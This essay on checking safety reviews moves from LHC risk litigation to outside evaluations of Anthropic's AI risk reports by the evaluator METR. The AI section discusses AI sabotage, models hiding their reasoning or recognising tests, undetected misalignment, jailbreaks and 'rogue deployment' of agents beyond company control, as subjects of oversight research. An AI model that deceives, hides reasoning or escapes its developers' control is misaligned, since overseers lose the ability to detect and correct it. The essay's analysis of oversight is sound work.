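When the science is too difficult for a judge to assess, *The Black Hole Case* proposes examining how the safety review was produced. The judge would ask how new the theory is, how often physicists in the field have changed their minds, and how many assumptions and calculations the argument needs. The judge would also ask whether group loyalty or a tight schedule discouraged doubt, and what the reviewers stood to gain. The court could order people to produce documents and testify, which no outside critic can do. Johnson later suggested comparing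 what scientists say about their own experiments with what they say about other risks. For example, the physicist Lisa Randall warned that experts in finance can be shortsighted and have conflicts of interest, but she was willing to trust physicists about the LHC.

Johnson (2016) argues in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* that courts are better placed than government agencies or politicians to assess the risks of scientific experiments. US law largely leaves agencies to judge the risks of their own experiments, and politicians with short terms have little reason to worry about a disaster that may be decades away. A judge has time, independence and the power to question both sides, and can recognise haste or self-interest without training in physics.

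Physicists can object that a critic who thinks they have made a mistake should say where it is. Johnson thinks this is a fair demand in a seminar but not when other people bear the risk, since an undiscovered error can still cause a disaster. Another objection is that scientists have often been wrong, so his method could stop any experiment. Johnson responds that judges should distrust new and fast-changing theories more than old ones. To keep judges from second-guessing every official decision, he would limit such lawsuits to dangers that are both catastrophic and irreversible.

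These answers do not remove the main difficulty. In Ord and colleagues' formula, the reviewers' interests and past mistakes affect the estimated chance that the safety argument is flawed, but not the chance of disaster if it is. Suppose a judge finds so much bias that he puts the chance of a flaw at one in ten. If the chance of disaster given a flaw is one in 1,000, the risk is one in 10,000, which is far too high. If the chance given a flaw is one in a trillion, the risk is one in ten trillion, which would satisfy Calogero's limit. To choose between these figures, the judge needs the physics that Johnson's method was supposed to avoid.

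Johnson would also let a judge halt a project based on a single kind of evidence, such as the reviewers' interests. Almost any large experiment relies on experts who want it to succeed, so this evidence does little to distinguish dangerous projects from safe ones. A record of past mistakes can also be misleading, because scientists who publish a lot have more work for others to correct.

Johnson's own article shows how hard the physics is for a lawyer. He treats the threshold in Plaga's second objection as a minimum length, although it is a mass. To show that physicists tolerate high risks, he says the Brookhaven panel was comfortable with a one-in-5,000 chance of destroying the Earth. He took that figure from Kent's paper, where it was twice as high as it should have been. Neither mistake ruins his argument, but a judge who relied on such an article would probably not have noticed them.

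A court could do more good with a milder order than one stopping the machine. It could require the laboratory to disclose who wrote the safety review and what they stood to gain, and to answer each specific objection in public. Such an order would have required CERN to answer Plaga's second argument. It would not have helped in Switzerland, because CERN's immunity would still have kept the case out of court.

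### What criticism costs

Answering objections takes up the time of the same few experts whose work needs checking. Answering 200 objections at one day each would take an expert most of a working year. Ellis told *Physics World* in 2010 that the LHC safety reviews had no scientific motivation and that their result was a foregone conclusion, although he accepted that CERN had to show that its arguments were valid. Experts who see safety reviews this way are unlikely to do them with much curiosity.

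The critics who come forward also tend to be people who are already worried or have little to lose. Johnson suggests that a particle physicist with private doubts might fear for tenure or publications, since about half the world's particle physicists come to CERN for their research. Calogero left his colleagues' names out of his acknowledgements so that nobody would think they agreed with him. Published objections are therefore a poor guide to how many specialists have doubts.

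Speaking publicly about these risks can draw insults or raise fears of violence. Ellis called the LHC's critics "nuts" and implied that Wagner was suing for money, although Wagner had asked for an injunction and no damages. In 1993 two physicists mentioned the Bevalac's closed-door meetings in a magazine article. The FBI then put them on a list of possible targets of the Unabomber, who was sending bombs to scientists and engineers. The bomber's papers did not contain their names.

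Campaigners and press officers can both benefit from strengthening a public statement by removing the qualifications that made it accurate. "The LHC could destroy the Earth" makes a better headline than "one safety argument has a gap", and a laboratory that needs public money gains from saying there is "no conceivable danger".

Some details are also dangerous to publish. A full account of how a virus could escape from a laboratory might help a terrorist, whereas a strangelet calculation would not. AI companies withhold parts of their risk reports for similar reasons. In these cases, the reviewers can publish the structure of the argument and its main assumptions, and let a few outsiders with no stake in the project read the rest. Most of the people who would have read a full public version then can't check the withheld parts, so the choice of outsiders matters more.

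### Sorting objections

The most useful filter is to require critics to name the step they dispute or the pathway they think the reviewers missed. Wagner and Kent did this by asking what would happen if strangelets decayed before reaching a star, and Plaga did it by questioning the minimum mass. "Scientists have been wrong before" is true but doesn't identify a step, and one general answer can cover every objection of that kind. If three-quarters of the 200 objections are like this, the experts have 50 left to answer individually.

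Critics should say how much the estimate would change if they are right. The experts can then start with the objections that would push the risk over the acceptable limit, however implausible they sound, and leave harmless corrections for later. Someone without technical training may notice a real problem but be unable to estimate its effect, so the organisers need an editor who can help.

In return, the reviewers should publish an answer to every objection that passes the filter, by a fixed date and without remarks about the critic. Giddings and Mangano used part of their short reply to point out that Plaga had left one "or" out of a quotation. An outsider should decide which objections are closed, because reviewers have a motive to declare the matter settled. A public list of the open objections would also show later readers where to start.

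Paying people to find errors can attract critics who are not already campaigning on the issue. The Red Team Challenge, in which five critics examined a psychology study, paid about $280 for each critical error, far less than it costs to run a flawed study. But paying the same for every error would encourage critics to collect misprints, so the payment should depend on how much the error changes the conclusion. Critics of a safety review should also be paid for showing that the estimated risk is too high.

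## Outside reviews of AI companies' risk reports

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes reports on whether its AI systems could contribute to a catastrophe. It withholds some passages, so a critic in the position of Kent or Wagner could test only part of the argument. Since 2025 it has let METR, a Berkeley, California, nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, read withheld material and publish an opinion on the reports. METR at first commented on Anthropic's reasoning, but by November 2026 it was using the company's internal data to make its own assessment of the risk.

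### The pilot of October 2025

Anthropic's first report of this kind covered sabotage, meaning harmful actions that an AI system takes on its own and that help cause a later catastrophe. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the models in use in summer 2025 posed a very low but not quite negligible risk.

According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic considered nine ways sabotage could lead to disaster and relied on three general claims about its Claude Opus 4 model: that it was unreliable at complex tasks taking more than tens of minutes, that it could not reliably hide its reasoning during such tasks, and that it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations. The first two claims both depend on the model's limited ability, so they might both fail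 for a more capable model. METR also linked the second claim to the third, because it thought Opus 4 might have harmful tendencies that its written reasoning did not reveal, which would make Anthropic's tests of its goals less conclusive than the company believed. METR considered this unlikely and agreed that the risk was low.

An internal Anthropic team that stress-tests such arguments also reviewed the report. METR had a draft of that internal review, so the two reviews are not fully independent. METR also saw the unredacted report and samples of data from earlier tests, and interviewed key employees. Anthropic answered a list of questions about assumptions METR considered crucial, but METR could not publish the answers.

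METR graded its objections by severity. A minor issue was very unlikely to change the main conclusion, a significant one cast real doubt on some claim without affecting that conclusion, and a critical one would probably have affected it. A draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, while the published version listed 9 minor and 3 significant. Some of those 12 were new, so more than 11 of the original 23 were dropped, many because Anthropic had corrected its report.

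One remaining objection concerned jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's restrictions. Anthropic had counted the model's vulnerability to them as evidence that it was bad at complex tasks, but METR saw almost no connection between the two. METR also wanted Anthropic to state which evidence was essential, so that readers would know which results, if wrong, would change the conclusion.

The exchange improved the report but obscured the quality of the first draft. A reader deciding how far to trust a report that nobody outside has reviewed needs the list of 23 issues rather than the list of 12. METR changed its practice in 2026. For each of its next two reviews of Anthropic's reports, it published separate assessments of the text it first received and the corrected text, and told readers to refer to the first assessment.

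### Accepted conclusions and inadequate evidence

The first of those reviews, in March 2026, covered a sabotage report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR saw five passages missing from the public version. It again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it thought several supporting claims were weak without more analysis. The model might have recognised some of Anthropic's tests as tests, which would make its good behaviour in them less informative, and the tests had missed some minor misbehaviour. METR's confidence rested partly on evidence from outside the report, since the public had by then used the model for weeks without a major incident.

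In May 2026 METR reviewed a different argument, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic had based this argument partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR found that the survey had too few respondents, coarse answer options and a framing that could affect the replies. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative.

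In an invented example of such a miscount, a company asks 16 employees whether a model could already do their research for them. Fifteen say no and one does not reply, but the company reports 16 negative answers. If about 18% of the whole staff would have said yes, a random sample of 15 would still include none of them about one time in 20. With 16 real answers, that percentage would be about 17%. The miscount barely changes the result, and the small sample is a much greater weakness. The missing answer is still worth pursuing, because the person who did not reply may have been the one with doubts.

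METR's more serious objection was that Anthropic had left out the possibility of an AI system substantially speeding up AI research long before it could do all of that research, which could also contribute to a catastrophe. Ord and colleagues would call the miscount a calculation error and the omission a model error.

METR would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that had accumulated since the model's release, including METR's own evaluations and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. Anthropic planned to correct its text, but METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers those corrections, still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

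METR's agreement thus relied in both cases on evidence that did not exist when Anthropic released the model. That evidence also varies in quality. If a model can do something remarkable, some of its many users will probably discover it within weeks, so the lack of such discoveries is evidence against great hidden ability. The lack of a disaster is much weaker evidence of safety, because a model with a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe would get through eight weeks without one 99.8% of the time.

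### Reviewing the August report from its text

Anthropic published its next report on 14 August 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the report covered the period up to 15 July and raised the company's estimate of the risk from misalignment from very low to low. Misalignment means AI systems pursuing aims their developers did not intend.

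Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes its case in eight main claims, most of which include a verbal probability. One is that the models are "very unlikely" to have a severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. Anthropic supports this claim with four arguments, based on earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, how it trained these particular models, and tests of their behaviour. From each argument, it concludes that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

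Whether four such arguments together justify "very unlikely" depends on how independent they are. Suppose experience with earlier models puts the chance of hidden misalignment at 20%, and each of the other three lines of evidence is half as likely to look reassuring if the model is misaligned as if it is not. If the three are independent, the chance falls to about 3%, but if one shared weakness would make all three look reassuring together, they count as one and the chance falls only to about 11%. Anthropic acknowledges in the report that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and several of the arguments could share this weakness.

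The report also contains Claude's review of the misalignment assessment. Claude may well find gaps in the argument, and these count regardless of who finds them. But its approval is little evidence that the assessment is sound, because the report is about whether Anthropic's models can be trusted.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this part of the report for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the company's internal version and called their review relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher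 risk.

When a reviewer reaches the author's conclusion for different reasons, this gives some support to the conclusion but not to the author's argument. The reasons also affect how long the reassurance lasts, because good safeguards might keep working with a stronger model, but reassurance based on limited capability ends as soon as the company builds one. Jurkovic and colleagues published more than three months after the period the report covered, and by then METR had already issued summaries of its tests of two newer Claude models.

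A favourable review of one section of a risk report is no evidence about the others. METR's two reviews of the August report covered misalignment and automated research. The Next Web thought the most serious disclosure was in a third section, on chemical and biological weapons, where Anthropic revealed that filters meant to block help with such weapons had been off in 133 million chats with contractors.

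### An estimate from internal data

In November METR published two more documents. One reviewed the August report's section on automated research. The other, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much faster Anthropic was improving its models than before, without starting from the company's own answer.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. They compared how fast the score rose from March 2024 to October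 2025 with how fast it rose after that.

The table gives the resulting estimates, as reported by Bot Mutiny and by Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with before |
| --- | --- |
| METR's main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
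| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| Staff polls on their own productivity | about 12 times |

The first interval covers only uncertainty about each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. Published alone, it would have made the estimate look more certain than it was, which is the mistake the Lewis group found in the reactor study. METR avoided this by also publishing the alternatives, most of which it said fitted the data about equally well.

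METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, or Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low. Even a small error in the earlier scores would have a large effect on the acceleration, because it would flatten the earlier trend and steepen the later one. For example, if a score rises from 100 to 115 in 18 months and then to 134 in the next 12, the rate goes from 10 to 19 points a year, an acceleration of 1.9. If the middle score should have been 118, the rates are 12 and 16, and the acceleration is 1.3.

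METR treated the staff polls as very loose evidence, as it had the survey in May. An employee who works 12 times faster at a desk may still have to wait for a long training run, and many quick experiments lead nowhere. The interviews left the cause of the acceleration unclear. One researcher described trying far more ideas because AI made each one quicker to implement, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration.

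This is much closer to an independent re-derivation than the October review. Jurkovic and colleagues could say whether Anthropic's conclusion followed from its evidence, but the November team could arrive at a different number because it chose its own methods, fitted its own trend and considered explanations that Anthropic might not have raised. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the METR team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that the team stopped looking when it found the answer it wanted.

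But both groups still relied on the same evidence. Anthropic supplied the scores, the index and the people to interview, and could decline individual requests. METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so it could not test them itself. If the scores were misleading, METR's estimate and Anthropic's would both be wrong. Rerunning some of the benchmarks on those models would have removed part of this shared source of error.

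### Where the two estimates differed

Anthropic wrote in its public August report that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite. According to Brinsa, the company's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

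Anthropic's public statement was defensible because 1.97 is less than two, but no measurement of this kind is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. If the uncertainty around 1.97 followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3, there would be a 46% chance that the true figure was above two. Anthropic had a reason to put the chance somewhat lower, but not to leave out the possibility. CERN's summaries of Giddings and Mangano's study had also been firmer than the study itself, but anyone could discover that by reading both, whereas only people with the private version could check Anthropic's public statement against it.

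The August and November figures also don't measure quite the same thing. Anthropic's statement was about how much AI was speeding up research, while METR's doubling includes speedup from every cause. If, for example, progress is twice as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI by itself has made progress 1.8 times as fast. The report also covered models up to July, while METR estimated the pace in October. METR's estimate could therefore be right without Anthropic's having been wrong in July.

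The number mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has an early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, reading the policy and the assessment as implying that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She did not present this as METR's official position.

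The November result also weakens the October one, because Jurkovic and colleagues had based their agreement mainly on the models' limited capabilities. If those limits would have kept the risk low for another year at the old pace of progress, they would keep it low for about six months at twice that pace.

### What the redactions removed

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the November assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said the redactions were aimed at confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. METR could tell readers that Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's conclusions depended significantly on it, under principles METR had published on 14 October. METR therefore added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but noted that some redactions were hard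 to describe without revealing what they covered.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster, according to Brinsa. This is a better reason for secrecy than most companies have, because a faster race between developers could increase the danger. But withholding the details also serves Anthropic's commercial interests, and a reader cannot tell which consideration decided a particular redaction. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

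In the 2025 pilot, METR compared the redacted report with the full one and found few redactions, all marked where they occurred and justified on balance. Its agreement depended on one withheld point, the difference in capability between successive models, so it asked for a summary of that point, and Anthropic added one. In 2026, however, the withheld material was less reassuring than what the public could read. After seeing examples missing from the public version of the August report, Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The admission that the acceleration might exceed a factor of two was also in the private version. Readers who assume that redacted material is no more worrying than the published text may be too optimistic, though two cases do not prove a pattern.

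Redaction also reduces the number of people who can find a mistake in METR's own work. If each careful reader had a 2% chance of catching an error, 100 readers would catch it 87% of the time, but the six METR staff who now work inside Anthropic would catch it only 11% of the time. Professional evaluators with weeks to work should do better than 2%, but each of the six would need a chance of about 29% to match the 100 readers.

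The formal terms do not predict how much a company will remove, as three METR publications from autumn 2026 illustrate. The first row is from METR (2026), which summarizes pre-release tests of Claude Mythos 5.1.

| Date and subject | What METR worked from | Anthropic's rights over the text | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 September, tests of a new model | 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire, one interview and a few tests of its own | To review and edit | METR approved the final text |
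| 20 October, misalignment review | The internal risk report | To veto or redact | No redactions, minor changes of wording |
| 5 November, acceleration assessment | Internal data and about 15 interviews | To redact non-public information | Most of the key evidence removed |

Anthropic could have suppressed the October review entirely but removed nothing from it, whereas in November it held a narrower right and redacted heavily. This is probably because the October reviewers had seen less that was worth hiding. Reviewers with better access learn more that they cannot publish, so the public may get better conclusions with less evidence for them. Even an unused veto can influence how reviewers word their findings, because they know it exists. Jurkovic and colleagues state that they changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's review of their text.

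### Access, money and a common outlook

On 15 October, Anthropic announced new terms in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It promised METR access similar to an employee's and stated that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. A Japanese news report, 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026), describes the access as nearly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk team and states that Anthropic cannot veto the publication of risk analyses. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that Anthropic can still require some redactions. The November assessment is a poor test of the new terms because nine of its eleven weeks of work came before the announcement.

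Financial dependence is the easiest kind to rule out. METR took no payment for the November work, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR mostly used to analyse data. METR accepts such credits and access from several AI companies. It also has other sources of support, and reported in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months.

An evaluator that studies AI companies from the inside needs their permission, and a company can stop inviting evaluators who embarrass it. Anthropic has not done this so far. In March a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the company's systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new weaknesses, and in May METR judged the evidence in the February report inadequate. Anthropic gave METR more access afterwards. But METR has never publicly said that a report's main conclusion was wrong, and nobody knows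 how Anthropic would respond if it did.

In all five of its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low. An honest and competent reviewer would have agreed each time if the risk really was low, but so would a reviewer who shared the company's blind spots. The agreement alone therefore doesn't show which kind of reviewer METR is. METR's detailed objections are better evidence of its independence, because a friendly reviewer would have had little reason to call the evidence inadequate while accepting the conclusion.

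People in the same professional circles can share assumptions even when they have no financial ties. In 2025, for example, METR accepted that Anthropic's nine pathways covered the risk of sabotage well enough, but someone from another field might find the list less complete. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) makes the related point that scientists outside the AI companies move in different circles, and would suffer from a catastrophe without gaining nearly as much from faster progress as company employees do. Evaluators who work in a company's offices get better access to the evidence but also become closer to the people they are judging. Anthropic is also working with other evaluators, including SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, whose different backgrounds could help if they examine some of the same claims as METR.

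Panko's experiment with spreadsheets suggests a way to measure how well outside reviews work. A third party could plant a few errors in a risk report, such as a miscounted survey or an unsupported step, and give copies to several evaluators without telling them where the errors were. The share of errors each evaluator found would be a better guide to their reliability than their reputation or funders. The third party would have to use a copy that nobody relied on and reveal the errors afterwards.

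### One evaluator at four companies

METR had already tried setting the question itself in a pilot assessment. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. The pilot focused on "rogue deployment", in which AI agents operate inside a company beyond its control. METR stated that, except where noted in the report, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

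An evaluator who reviews a single company's report mostly has to accept the company's choice of threats and evidence. METR asked four companies about the same risk over the same month, so it could compare their answers, much as the asteroid centres can compare their probabilities for the same object and date. It is also harder for a company to refuse a request as unreasonable if three competitors have agreed to it. But all four companies took part voluntarily, so the pilot provides no evidence about developers who would have refused.

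Using one evaluator at every company creates its own shared source of error. If METR's method misses a danger, it will miss it at all four companies, and the four results will agree. Finding such an error requires at least two evaluators working separately at the same company with different methods. This would cost more than the four-company design and expose confidential information to more people, so it would make most sense for a claim on which the whole safety argument depends.

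### Repeating the underlying research

A new estimate can still be wrong if the research behind it is wrong. Cotra argues that checking companies' safety claims is premature, because most are too vague to confirm or refute, and scientists have no settled way to measure whether an AI system would try to escape human control. She thinks it matters more that companies and outside investigators produce more and better evidence and publish as much of it as they can. A company could then test a competitor's method on its own models. Scientists could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to choose a lenient one.

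This is a good argument for doing more than verification, but the additional work is less separate from verification than it implies. METR's objections to the survey were both a check on Anthropic's claim and a design for a better study, with more respondents, a different framing and more detailed answer options. If the company allowed it, anyone could repeat the survey with these changes, and a different result would be informative about the original claim.

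Cotra's own example, METR's investigation of an incident involving OpenAI's agents and the AI company Hugging Face, also has limits. METR published an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code. Cotra believes a careful reader can interpret the findings about as well as she can. That may be true, but a reader who wanted to repeat the analysis would have to guess what METR had asked its tools to do. EconoTimes reports a similar concern from Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, who said that repeatable tests and expertise matter alongside access.

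Rerunning a test with the original prompts cannot reveal that the test measures the wrong thing, such as how a model behaves when it detects that it is being tested. To find that kind of error, a second group has to design its own test of the claim. If a company cannot safely publish its test materials, it could still publish the claim, the number of trials and the result that would have changed its conclusion, and let a second team test the same model under a confidentiality agreement.

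Congress could also obtain the evidence that readers cannot see by subpoenaing Anthropic, as the journalist Kelsey Piper has proposed. Mowshowitz, who wanted fewer redactions but preferred a redacted assessment to none, endorses the proposal. A committee with the full assessment could hire its own experts to rework METR's estimate without publishing details that might help competitors. It would have to act quickly, because the models change every few months. The August report also covered Model 2, a system Anthropic does not plan to release, so outsiders will not be able to repeat any of the tests on it unless the company gives them access.
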